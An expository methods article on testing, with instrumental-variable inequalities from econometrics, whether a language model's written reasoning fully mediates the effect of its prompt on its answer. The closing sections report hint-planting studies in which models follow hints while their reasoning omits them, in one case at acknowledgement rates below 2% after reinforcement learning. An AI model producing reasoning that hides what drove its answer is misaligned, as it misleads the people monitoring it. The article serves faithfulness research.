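# Testing whether a model's written reasoning is the only route from its input to its answer: the instrumental-variable approach

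## Written reasoning, instruments and the exclusion restriction

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a user asks a question, most current models write out some working before answering. This working is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. People who read it to learn why the model answered as it did are assuming that the answer came from the text. The text explains the answer only to the extent that this is true. A model can also take its answer directly from the prompt, or from internal calculation that it never writes down.

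Economists have long worked on a similar problem. They know that a policy changed some outcome, suspect that it did so through one channel, and want to know whether any other channel carried part of the effect. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that none did. It is part of the method of instrumental variables, which econometricians began to develop in the 1920s, and it has implications that data can contradict. No published study appears to have tested all of these implications on a language model, although several experiments on written reasoning have suitable designs.

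### From prompt to answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from all the text so far, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The procedure is the same for reasoning and answer. *CausalFlip* (2026) describes the output as one sequence, which the researcher splits into reasoning tokens s and answer tokens y, with each token depending on everything before it. Given a prompt x, the model draws s from p(s | x) and then y from p(y | x, s). The second expression includes x because the prompt is still available when the model writes its answer, so the prompt may affect the answer without going through the written reasoning.

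In a causal graph, arrows run from cause to effect. Here, one arrow runs from the input to the written reasoning, another runs from the reasoning to the answer, and a third possible arrow runs directly from the input to the answer. Hidden computation, meaning calculation in the model's internal activations that the text does not state, has arrows into both the reasoning and the answer. This graph is coarser than the one in Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024). *The Quest for the Right Mediator* treats the network's entire computation graph as the full causal graph and every component as a possible mediator, meaning a node between cause and effect, so written reasoning is one very large mediator among many small ones.

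A correlation between a model's written reasoning and its answer is weak evidence that the reasoning affected the answer, because hidden computation can influence both. If the activations already make answer B likely before the reasoning begins, the text will tend to support B and the answer will tend to be B, whether or not the text affected the answer. The activations are an unmeasured common cause for a researcher who records only one feature of the text or pools many different questions, even though they are not an outside influence, since an ordinary model computes them from the prompt and the text so far.

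There is evidence that the direct arrow exists in practice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues, who found parallel pathways inside the same model. One solves the problem by a shortcut, another follows the written steps, and the two converge in later layers. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) prevented written reasoning by beginning the answer for the model and cutting it short after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 16.0 points from chain of thought compared with these forced answers, but only 2.7 points compared with its answers when they just asked for the answer alone. The gains differ because a model asked for the answer alone can still write out its reasoning, and nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons. Estimates of what a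 model can do from the prompt alone are therefore often too high.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the network's activations at the reasoning tokens and compares the damage with that from matched control replacements. In some cases the reasoning-specific damage was close to zero, even though the text read plausibly. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend more on their text than larger untuned models did, so the strength of the bypass should be measured case by case.

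### A letter about flu shots

Instrumental variables are suited to studying treatments that people choose. Patients who get a flu shot differ from those who do not; in one American clinic they were older and more often had chronic lung disease. Simply comparing the two groups' hospital visits would mix the effect of the vaccine with the effect of poor health. McDonald, Hiu and Tierney avoided this problem by randomly choosing which physicians received reminders to vaccinate eligible patients.

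Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, reanalysed data on 2,893 patients observed in 1980, a severe flu year. Among patients whose physician got no letter, 19.0% had the shot and 9.2% later went into hospital with respiratory problems. Among those whose physician got a letter, 30.7% had the shot and 7.8% went into hospital. The letter is the instrument, a variable that the experimenter assigns at random and that shifts the suspected channel, here vaccination. A researcher needs four assumptions to attribute the drop in hospital admissions to the vaccine. Imbens (2014) discusses them at length in *Instrumental Variables*, and Girard and Guyonvarch (2023) list them compactly in *Bridging Methodologies*.

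Independence means that the letter is unrelated to how a patient would respond or fare under any condition, which random assignment ensures. Relevance means that the letter changes the vaccination rate, which anyone can check by comparing 19.0% with 30.7%. The exclusion restriction requires that the letter affect hospital visits only through vaccination. Monotonicity requires that no patient would have had the shot without the letter but missed it with the letter.

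Monotonicity leaves three kinds of patient. Always-takers get the shot whether or not their physician receives a letter (about 19% of this sample), never-takers go without it either way (about 69%), and compliers get it only if their physician receives a letter (about 12%). No one can tell for certain which patients are compliers, since each patient is in only one of the two conditions.

Imbens calls exclusion the most critical of these assumptions and typically the most controversial, and the flu letter shows why. An always-taker gets the vaccine with or without the letter, so under exclusion the letter cannot alter that patient's chance of a hospital stay. When Hirano and colleagues allowed for such an effect in their model, they estimated that the letter reduced hospital stays by 5.3 percentage points among always-takers and 3.7 among compliers. A physician who received the letter might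 also have advised patients on avoiding infection, given other treatment or vaccinated earlier. The estimates are imprecise and depend on modelling choices, so they cast doubt on exclusion without refuting it. If exclusion is instead assumed for everybody, the same data yield an estimated reduction of 8.2 points among compliers, and a reader would attribute all of it to the vaccine.

In later trials, researchers wrote to patients directly. *Electronic Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccination in Immunocompromised Individuals* reports a Danish experiment in which researchers randomly assigned citizens with chronic conditions to receive either no letter or one of six electronic letters in the 2023/24 season. Recipients could respond by avoiding crowds as well as by booking a shot.

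### Potential outcomes and full mediation

Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, apply this framework to channels rather than treatments, and their notation also works for language models. Let D be 0 for the original prompt and 1 for the altered one. M is the mediator, the suspected channel, which here is the written reasoning or some recorded feature of it. M(d) is the value the mediator would take under input d, and Y(d,m) is the answer that would result if the input were d and the mediator were m. The researcher sees only D, M(D) and Y(D, M(D)), which are the input given, the reasoning that followed and the resulting answer.

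Full mediation is the hypothesis that

Y(0,m) = Y(1,m) for every m.

Under this equation, the input makes no further difference once the mediator is fixed. The equation has to hold for every run. If an altered prompt pushed some runs directly from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right, the average direct effect would be zero, but full mediation would still be false. This condition is mathematically the same as the exclusion restriction. Kwon and Roth observe that if it holds together with independence and monotonicity, D is a valid instrument for the effect of M on Y, so tests that economists built for instruments can be used to test full mediation.

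Suppose the altered prompt adds the remark that a professor favours option C, and let M record whether the reasoning mentions the remark. Suppose also that in one run the reasoning would not mention the remark under either prompt, so M(0) = M(1) = 0. If this run answers B without the remark and C with it, then Y(0,0) is B and Y(1,0) is C, so the remark affected the answer by some route other than being mentioned. Runs like this one, whose mediator is the same under both inputs, are called unmoved runs and correspond to the always-takers and never-takers of the flu study. Runs whose mediator changes are called moved runs and correspond to the compliers.

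This assumes that one run can have two possible histories. The unit, which in a medical trial is a patient, is here one question together with one set of random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise. The sampler adds a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the score of each candidate token and picks the token with the largest total. The resulting texts have the same probabilities as under ordinary sampling, but all the randomness comes from the list of random numbers. Once that list is fixed, the model's output is a deterministic function of its input, so M(0) and M(1) are the reasoning that the same list produces under the two prompts. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this to student writing by recording the random numbers, changing the target score in the prompt and replaying the same numbers.

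Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention yet imply different things about what a particular run would have done. A different sampler with identical token probabilities could pair the runs differently, so whether a run counts as moved depends partly on how one describes the sampling. The tests need only the frequency of each combination of reasoning and answer under each prompt, which does not depend on that description.

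Models are better subjects than patients in one respect, because runs that start from a fresh context do not influence one another, whereas one person's flu shot may protect the neighbours. Hirano and colleagues concede that assuming there is no such influence is undesirably strong for an infectious disease.

Full mediation is different from faithfulness. Full mediation means that the input affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Faithfulness, which authors define in several ways, here means the degree to which the content of that reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

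### Changing the input and editing the reasoning

Experiments on written reasoning come in two designs. In the input design, the researcher changes the prompt and lets the model write its own reasoning. The instrument is D, and the suspected channel is the reasoning. For example, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a hint to the prompt and divides its effect on the answer into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning. The part that passes through the reasoning could be substantial even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

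In the input design, the exclusion restriction requires that switching the prompt not change the answer when the reasoning is held fixed. The model can still use the prompt when it answers, since p(y | x, s) conditions on x, so we have to assume that the difference between the prompts has no direct effect on the answer. This assumption is stronger if M is a coarse feature of the reasoning, such as whether it mentions the hint, because the switch must then also have no effect through parts of the text that M doesn't record.

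In the edit design, the researcher keeps the prompt the same and alters the reasoning, so the instrument, Z, is now the edit. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the start of the model's reasoning and lets the model continue. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value in a calculation, uses a symbolic program to recompute the answer that should follow, and records whether the model's answer matches. Because the researcher manipulates the text, the text can no longer serve as the mediator. The suspected mediator is narrower, either the content of the edited step or the conclusion that step leads to.

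In the edit design, exclusion requires the edit to affect the answer only through that content or conclusion. But an edit can act in many other ways. For example, the inserted words may be unlike anything the model would have written, or the new value may conflict with the prompt and lead the model to correct it. *Correctness Conditioning* includes a placebo condition to check for such effects, using an edit that preserves the meaning and should leave the answer unchanged. A placebo can reveal the effects of tampering itself, but not a reaction that only a wrong value provokes.

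Some terms and symbols have different meanings across these literatures. "Compliance" in *Correctness Conditioning* means that the final answer follows the edit, while a complier in econometrics is a unit whose mediator follows the instrument. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses Z for the instruction given to the model, which is an input and so corresponds to D.

Randomisation is easy in both designs. A script can toss a coin before every run, or put the same question through both conditions a thousand times, which a physician could not do with a patient. That is enough to establish that the instrument changed the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs* is right to attribute differences between its conditions to the inserted text, because the query is identical throughout. But this comparison, like comparing hospital visits with and without the letter, does not show which route the effect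 took. Relevance is nearly as easy to establish, by counting how often the mediator changes. Whether monotonicity holds depends on the feature being measured. A model can hardly mention a hint that is absent from its prompt, so for that feature the assumption holds almost by definition, but a small change of prompt can shift other features of a long text in either direction.

Imbens notes, however, that an experiment's design typically does not guarantee the exclusion restriction, except in double-blind placebo trials of a single dose. An experimenter cannot blind a model to a prompt it can still read while writing the answer, and removing the prompt would change the system under study.

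### Stating what the conclusion rests on

Economists are used to defending the exclusion restriction in print, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the internal workings of neural networks, mostly are not, according to Lin and Liu (2026) in *Position*. They examined ten papers in the field and found none with a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which data support a causal claim, though six discussed such assumptions in part. The papers instead reported validation, meaning that an intervention had changed the model's behaviour as expected. Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification", because a change in behaviour shows that the intervention had an effect, but attributing that effect to the proposed mechanism requires a further assumption. One assumption on their list, "pathway exclusivity", is closely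 related to the exclusion restriction. It requires that an intervention on one part of a network not activate dormant parallel circuits.

The audit is weak evidence of a field-wide habit. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand. Their extension to 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but the coders worked from abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The logical point does not depend on how many papers have this problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about steering, the practice of adding a chosen direction to a model's activations. If the added direction reliably makes the model more polite, the experiment has identified a way to control politeness, but not an internal variable that represents politeness and that the model ordinarily uses.

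*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) each present a prompting method that uses front-door adjustment to estimate the effect of a question on the answer. This technique can handle unmeasured common causes, but only if the mediator lies on every path from cause to effect. Both methods treat the written reasoning as the mediator, so they assume full mediation, meaning that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Because the standard conditions can fail, both use a conditional version that adjusts for further variables, but adjusting for confounders does not account for a direct effect of the question on the answer.

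Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail. They do not ask anyone to adopt instrumental variables, but the exclusion restriction is a good candidate for such a test because, together with independence and monotonicity, it limits how often each combination of mediator and answer can appear under the two values of the instrument.

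## The test in its original setting: a job-search experiment in Saudi Arabia

Kwon and Roth demonstrate these limits with a field experiment on women's employment. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group had agreed. The researchers then told half of the men, chosen at random, the true number.

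At the end of the session, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. The app was chosen by 23% of the men who hadn't received the information, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. The researchers phoned the men three to five months later. By then, about 16% of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the uninformed group.

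The app might account for the whole increase in applications, since it put more women in touch with employers. But men who had learned that their neighbours approved of working women might also have encouraged their wives in other ways. This matters to anyone planning an information campaign without an app. Bursztyn and colleagues had some indirect evidence for the second explanation. Months later, the informed men still believed that more of their neighbours approved, and they were more willing to sign their wives up for driving lessons. Neither finding shows that changed beliefs led to job applications.

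Most methods for separating such routes begin by estimating how much the app itself raises applications. This requires assuming that sign-up is as good as random among comparable couples. That assumption is doubtful here because husbands who choose the app may well have wives who already want to work. Kwon and Roth avoid the problem by asking only whether the app could account for the entire effect.

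In their notation, D is 1 if the man received the information, M is 1 if he signed his wife up for the app, and Y is 1 if she later applied for a job. Monotonicity means that the information never stopped a man from signing his wife up if he would otherwise have done so. To make this plausible, Kwon and Roth keep only the men who had underestimated their neighbours' support, since the true number was higher than each of them had guessed. This leaves 284 men, 139 of whom received the information.

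### Deriving the two inequalities

Monotonicity leaves the same three types as in the flu study. Here, compliers are the men who choose the app only if informed. Under full mediation, each wife has just two potential outcomes: Y(0), whether she would apply without the app, and Y(1), whether she would apply with it.

Some women applied for a job without having been signed up (Y = 1 and M = 0). Under full mediation, membership of this group works as follows.

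| Type | If the husband is uninformed | If the husband is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Never-taker | In the group if Y(0) = 1 | In the group if Y(0) = 1 |
| Complier | In the group if Y(0) = 1 | Never in the group |
| Always-taker | Never in the group | Never in the group |

The never-takers' row is the same in both columns, because neither their sign-up nor, under full mediation, their wives' applications can respond to the information. Compliers can only leave the group, since informing them moves them to M = 1. Random assignment makes the mix of types the same in both halves of the experiment, so

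P(Y=1, M=0 | D=0) = P(never-taker, Y(0)=1) + P(complier, Y(0)=1)

P(Y=1, M=0 | D=1) = P(never-taker, Y(0)=1).

The first line has an extra term, and a probability cannot be negative. Applying without the app must therefore be at least as common among the uninformed as among the informed. Nothing in the argument depends on Y = 1, so it also holds for any set A of outcomes:

P(M=0, Y in A | D=1) ≤ P(M=0, Y in A | D=0).

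For couples who did sign up, the inequality runs the other way. Always-takers have M = 1 in both conditions and cannot change, while compliers have M = 1 only when informed, so they can only add to the informed side:

P(M=1, Y in A | D=1) ≥ P(M=1, Y in A | D=0).

With a yes/no outcome, this means four comparisons, one for each combination of applying or not and signing up or not. In a language model experiment, unmoved runs add the same amount to both sides of every comparison, and moved runs can only shift frequency from M = 0 to M = 1.

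### What the Saudi data show

One of the four comparisons contradicted the prediction, because more women applied without the app in the informed group than in the uninformed group. Kwon and Roth obtain a p-value of 0.02, which means that a violation this large would be unlikely by chance if all the assumptions held. Other statistical procedures gave p-values between 0.018 and 0.03.

Under monotonicity, every informed woman without the app has a never-taker husband. If more women apply for jobs without the app in the informed group than in the uninformed group, the information must have changed whether some women with never-taker husbands applied. Dividing the excess by the share of never-takers gives a lower bound on the proportion of these women affected, estimated at 11%. The true proportion may be higher because the uninformed applicants without the app also include compliers, who have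 the app in the informed group and so are not counted there.

The same analysis puts the average effect of the information on never-takers between 11 and 18 percentage points, compared with 12 for everyone. If the direct effect were about the same for all three types, most of the total effect would not have come through the app. Kwon and Roth call that assumption strong, and the data can do little to test it because the lower bound for always-takers is zero. When they include all the men, whatever their initial beliefs, the bound for never-takers falls to 8%.

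The test does not identify the other route. Encouragement at home is the natural candidate, but the outcome was self-reported by husbands over the phone. A man who had heard that his neighbours approved of working women might have been more willing to mention that his wife had applied. That would also violate the inequality, because Y is the recorded answer and the information would have affected it without going through the app.

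### Sharpness, and what a pass leaves open

Kwon and Roth's conditions are sharp, meaning that they capture everything the assumptions imply about the observed data. If all four comparisons had satisfied the inequalities, there would therefore be a possible population that satisfies full mediation, independence and monotonicity and produces exactly the observed frequencies.

Such a population is easy to construct for a yes/no mediator. The never-takers get the outcomes seen among informed couples without the app, and the always-takers get those seen among uninformed couples with it. Subtracting the never-takers' frequencies from those of uninformed couples without the app leaves the compliers' Y(0), and subtracting the always-takers' frequencies from those of informed couples with the app leaves their Y(1). None of these remainders is negative if the inequalities hold, so no test could then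 reject full mediation from the same frequencies without further assumptions.

But the real population may differ from this one. Suppose the app is useless and the information alone persuades compliers' wives to apply. Compliers sign up exactly when they are informed, so the data would look the same as if the app had caused the whole effect. Full mediation would be false, but the experiment could not detect that. Kwon and Roth's method can therefore establish direct effects only among units whose mediator stays the same.

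The test also misses direct effects on never-takers that cancel out, because the frequencies then stay the same. Compliers can hide a direct effect too. Suppose 10% of uninformed couples applied without the app, of which 6 points were never-takers and 4 were compliers. When informed, the compliers leave this group. If the information also directly led additional never-takers, amounting to 4% of all couples, to apply, the total would return to 10% and the test would show no violation.

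### A rejection covers all the assumptions

The inequalities follow from full mediation, independence and monotonicity together, so a violation shows that at least one of the three is false. Random assignment ensures independence for the 500 men who took part. Independence is less certain for the 284 men in the analysis. Three quarters of 500 would be about 375, so some men are missing from the later data, and the missing men may differ between the two groups.

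Monotonicity would fail if there were defiers, men who would have chosen the app only if they had not received the information. A defier has M = 0 when informed, so his wife could add to the group whose size caused the violation. Kwon and Roth suggest that errors in measuring the men's initial beliefs might have let some defiers into the sample. They recalculated the bound for increasing shares of defiers, and it stayed above zero until defiers made up 7% of the population, or one for every three compliers. Since each defier can account for at most one extra applicant, this implies that the original excess was about 7 percentage points. That is a large share of men to be put off the app by learning that their neighbours approve of working women. However, the 7% comes from the point estimate, and a smaller share of defiers would make the violation statistically insignificant.

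Judea Pearl published an inequality in 1995 that needs no monotonicity at all. For every value m of the mediator,

Σ_y max_d P(Y=y, M=m | D=d) ≤ 1.

To apply it, we find, for each possible outcome y, the condition in which y occurs most often together with M = m, then add up these highest frequencies. Under full mediation, any unit observed with outcome y and mediator m has Y(m) = y, whichever condition it was in. The frequency of that combination therefore cannot exceed the share of all units with Y(m) = y. Every unit has only one value of Y(m), so these shares add up to 1, and the sum of the highest frequencies cannot exceed 1.

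Suppose a model answers B without mentioning a hint in 70% of runs when the prompt contains no hint, and answers C without mentioning the hint in 60% of runs when the prompt contains a hint pointing to C. These percentages sum to 130%, so at least 30% of runs must give B under the first prompt and C under the second without mentioning the hint under either. Mentioning the hint therefore cannot be the only channel through which the hint affects the answer.

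The test is weaker without the monotonicity assumption, and the Saudi experiment shows how much weaker it can be. In the full sample, 77% of uninformed men declined the app, and the wives of about 16% of informed men applied for a job. The sum for M = 0 therefore cannot be much above 0.93, regardless of how declining the app and applying for a job overlap, and the sum for M = 1 is smaller still. Pearl's inequality only requires each sum to be at most 1, so the data easily satisfy it even though they violate the monotone test.

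Kaido and Ponomarev (2026), in *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models*, offer a framework that makes the connection between the two tests clear. They list events that could not happen to the same unit under the assumptions. If every pair of events in a set is incompatible in this way, their probabilities can sum to at most 1. Consider these two:

- the wife applies without the app when her husband is informed;
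- she does not apply, and has no app, when he is uninformed.

Full mediation makes them incompatible, because Y(0) cannot be both 1 and 0, and adding up their probabilities gives one case of Pearl's inequality. Monotonicity brings in a further event, that the husband signs up when uninformed, which is incompatible with his declining when informed. The sum is now

P(Y=1, M=0 | D=1) + P(Y=0, M=0 | D=0) + P(M=1 | D=0) ≤ 1.

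The second and third terms cover everyone in the uninformed group except the women who applied without the app. Moving these terms to the right-hand side leaves P(Y=1, M=0 | D=0) there, which gives the inequality that the Saudi data violated. Monotonicity strengthens the test by ruling out more combinations. Kaido and Ponomarev also prove that such sums are sharp when the instrument has only two values, with or without monotonicity. When the instrument has more values, the exclusion restriction can have implications that these sums do not capture.

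Some failures of monotonicity are visible without looking at the outcome at all. Miranda (2026), in *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, uses this to split the conditions into two sets. The first set involves only the instrument and the mediator. For a yes/no mediator it reduces to the requirement that sign-up be at least as common among the informed as among the uninformed. The second set adds the outcome through the overlap

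Ψ_m = Σ_y min_d P(Y=y, M=m | D=d),

which is the largest share of units that could have mediator m and the same outcome in both conditions. Under full mediation, the share of units that stay at m cannot exceed Ψ_m. For an ordered mediator with monotonicity, the combined condition is

P(M ≥ m | D=0) ≤ Ψ_m + P(M > m | D=1) for every m.

If assignment was random and the first set of conditions fails, that is evidence against monotonicity, whether or not exclusion holds. If only the second set fails, the data are consistent with monotonicity alone but not with monotonicity and exclusion together. This is the case in the Saudi experiment, where sign-up rose as monotonicity predicts. Exclusion may still hold, however, because sign-up would also have risen if there had been some defiers and a larger number of compliers. To conclude that exclusion fails, a researcher still needs a reason to think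 that defiers are rare.

### Mediators with several values

In 1997, two years after Pearl's inequality, Balke and Pearl worked out what the assumptions imply when instrument, treatment and outcome each have two values, with and without monotonicity. Kitagawa extended the monotone version to continuous outcomes in 2015, showed that the resulting inequalities were sharp and proposed a statistical test. Huber and Mellace published another test in the same year. In 2017 Mourifié and Wan rewrote the conditions so that existing statistical methods could be applied to them. Kwon and Roth applied this work to mechanisms and derived sharp conditions for mediators with any finite number of values. Kaido and Ponomarev's framework also covers instruments with several values, such as the choice of prompt in an experiment with more than two prompts.

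With several values, a unit can move in many ways. Let θ_lk be the share of units whose mediator is l when D = 0 and k when D = 1, so that θ_kk is the share that stays at k. For any set A of outcomes, let

Δ_k(A) = P(Y in A, M=k | D=1) − P(Y in A, M=k | D=0).

This is the effect of the instrument on the frequency of having mediator k together with an outcome in A. Under full mediation, units that stay at k contribute nothing to it. Units that leave k can only lower it, and units that arrive at k can raise it by at most their own share. Corollary 3.1 of *Testing Mechanisms* therefore states that if full mediation holds, there must be some set of shares θ, consistent with the data and with any assumed restrictions on movement, such that for every k

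max_A Δ_k(A) ≤ Σ_{l≠k} θ_lk.

When the outcome has finitely many values, the worst set A is simply the set of outcomes that became more frequent at k, so no search is needed. The left-hand side is then the sum of those increases. For a yes/no mediator with monotonicity, the condition reduces to the two inequalities above. No unit can move to M = 0, so no outcome may become more frequent there.

The data do not generally reveal θ. Kwon and Roth give the example of a mediator with values 0, 1 and 2, whose frequencies change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%. This could happen because 20% of units moved from 0 to 2, or because 20% moved from 0 to 1 and another 20% from 1 to 2. In the first case 30% of all units stayed at 1, and in the second only 10% did. The test does not reject full mediation if at least one permissible set of shares satisfies the condition, so it has to consider all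 of them.

A linear program does this efficiently. It is a standard type of optimisation problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the shares θ_lk, arranged in a table whose rows must add up to the mediator's distribution under D = 0 and whose columns must add up to its distribution under D = 1. Monotonicity sets the entries for downward moves to zero, and a researcher who doubts it can instead cap their total at, say, 5%. The program then looks for the smallest number s such that

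max_A Δ_k(A) ≤ P(M=k | D=1) − θ_kk + s for every k.

If the smallest s is positive, no permissible pattern of movement makes the frequencies compatible with full mediation; otherwise, they are compatible. For an ordered mediator with monotonicity, a formula replaces the program. In the table with the fewest unmoved units, units move in short steps, as in the second reading of the example, where at least 30% of units stay at 0, 10% at 1 and 20% at 2. These frequencies describe a whole population, so a researcher working with a sample must also allow for chance variation.

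The size of a violation is informative as well. Let ν_k be the fraction of units staying at k whose outcome nevertheless depends on the instrument. Proposition 3.1 states that

θ_kk ν_k ≥ max{ max_A Δ_k(A) − Σ_{l≠k} θ_lk , 0 }.

The right-hand side is the part of the increase at k that cannot come from units moving to k, so it must come from units that stayed there. In the Saudi experiment no units move to M = 0, so the whole increase counts towards the bound, which gives the figure of 11%. When θ is uncertain, the smallest permissible value of θ_kk gives the conservative bound.

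If the data are consistent with the instrument having changed every unit's mediator, the bounds are all zero and the test has no power. The test works best when the instrument changes the mediator only a little but the outcome a lot, and it tends to weaken when the mediator has very many values. Merging values into a few bins restores some power, but requires the additional assumption that differences within a bin do not affect the outcome. Kwon and Roth offer a version that relaxes this assumption. It allows such differences to affect up to a stated fraction of units and checks whether the estimated direct effect is larger than that.

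Errors in recording the mediator need separate treatment. In a language model experiment, a program that labels whether each piece of reasoning mentions a hint will sometimes be wrong. If its error rates are known and depend only on the true label, a researcher can calculate the true frequencies from the recorded ones before running the test. But the error rates could easily depend on something else as well. For example, the program might detect mentions more reliably when the answer agrees with the hint.

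Kwon and Roth's second application tests two channels separately and together. In a trial in Pakistan, Baranov and colleagues offered cognitive behavioural therapy to mothers with depression and found, seven years later, that the women had more control over money. The proposed channels were a grandmother's presence in the household and a better relationship with the husband, scored from 1 to 5. The test rejected each as a complete explanation, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. At least 19% of the women who would have had no grandmother at home with or without the therapy were affected through some other route. When Kwon and Roth combined the two channels into one mediator, the p-value was 0.65.

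This is weak evidence that the two channels together explain the effect. The estimated lower bound on the share of unmoved women with a direct effect was still 7%. Combining the mediators also spreads about 600 women, from 40 separately assigned areas, over many more combinations of instrument, mediator and outcome. Kwon and Roth suggest having at least 15 independent observations for each combination. Even the simpler Saudi design had limited power. In simulated experiments of the same size, their preferred test detected a violation like the estimated one 63% of the time, and a violation about half as large only 19% of the time.

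## Hints planted in the prompt: is mentioning the hint the only channel?

One common experiment on written reasoning already has the right design for these inequalities. A researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options, usually a wrong one. The hint might be a remark that a professor favours C. The researcher then records whether the answer changed to C and whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

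Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Some of their hints were much less visible than a professor's opinion. In one version, the prompt began with several solved examples whose options had been reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). The researchers then tested whether the model argued for (A) on a new question where (A) was wrong. In a forum post about the paper, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin reports that such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged across 13 tasks. The written reasoning supported the biased answer, sometimes by exploiting an ambiguity in the question, and did not mention the bias. When the prompt contained no solved examples, asking for reasoning could make a model more susceptible to the bias than asking for the answer alone.

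Planting a hint is useful because the researcher then knows one real cause of the answer. But this covers only the planted cause, and Turpin calls the comparison a necessary but not sufficient test of faithfulness. Models also produce misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions instead, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?".

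In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two widely used exam collections, MMLU and GPQA. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model still acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

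Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit. For example, Young described the grading system in plain English, whereas Chen and colleagues hinted at the expected answer through a snippet of grading code. The acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hints as well as the model.

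### The inequality for a hint

Let D be 1 if the prompt contains the hint, let M be 1 if the reasoning mentions it, and let h be the option the hint points to. When the prompt doesn't contain the hint, the reasoning has nothing to mention, so M is always 0 and monotonicity holds by design. The only unmoved runs are therefore the never-mentioning runs, whose reasoning leaves the hint out even when the prompt contains it. They correspond to the husbands in Riyadh who would have declined the app with or without the information.

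If mentioning the hint is the only channel through which it affects the answer, the inequality from the Saudi experiment becomes

P(Y=h, M=0 | D=1) ≤ P(Y=h | D=0).

In words, the share of prompts with a hint on which the model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint must not exceed the share of prompts without a hint on which it gives that same answer. The same condition applies to every other option, but a hint that draws answers away from those options is unlikely to violate it. The inequalities for M = 1 always hold, since they only require a frequency to be at least zero.

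The following numbers are an invented illustration.

| Answer and reasoning | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted option, no mention | 10% | 35% |
| Hinted option, with a mention | 0% | 15% |
| Another option, no mention | 90% | 45% |
| Another option, with a mention | 0% | 5% |

The hint raises the share of runs choosing the hinted option from 10% to 50%. Of those 50 points, 35 come from runs that never mention the hint. At most 10 of the 35 can be runs that would have chosen the option anyway, since only 10% choose it without the hint. The inequality is therefore violated by the remaining 25 points. Runs that never mention the hint make up 80% of the runs given it, so the hint must have changed the answer in at least 0.25/0.80, or 31%, of them.

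With the hint, 35 of every 80 never-mentioning runs, or 44%, choose the hinted option. Without it, between 0 and 10 would. The hint therefore raises their rate by at least 31 and at most 44 percentage points, compared with 40 points for all runs.

Pearl's inequality also rejects full mediation. For M = 0, the highest frequency of the hinted option is 0.35 and that of the other options is 0.90, which add up to 1.25, while full mediation allows at most 1. Dropping monotonicity removed all the force of the test in the Saudi experiment, but it doesn't weaken the test here, because no run can have M = 1 without the hint. Pearl's sum exceeds 1 by exactly the 25 points found above.

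Now suppose that only 8% of hinted runs choose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and that 20% still mention it. The 8% is below the 10% seen without the hint, so Pearl's sum is 0.90 + 0.10 = 1 and the model passes the test. But the 10% of runs that choose this option without the hint might all be runs that would mention the hint if it were there. In that case, the hint caused every hinted answer given without a mention, and it affected a tenth of the runs that never mention it. The test cannot detect a direct effect on the runs that do mention the hint, which correspond to the compliers in the Saudi study. A model that mentions every hint therefore passes, whatever produced its answers.

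### From acknowledgement rates to the test

Published studies usually report a different quantity, the share of hint-following answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young counts an answer as hint-following if it differs from the model's answer without the hint and matches the hinted option. *CRoS* (2026) is stricter and counts only answers that changed from correct to the hinted wrong answer. It also uses open-ended questions to make a model less likely to guess the hinted answer by chance. The inequality depends on how often the hint changed the answer, which rates like these leave out.

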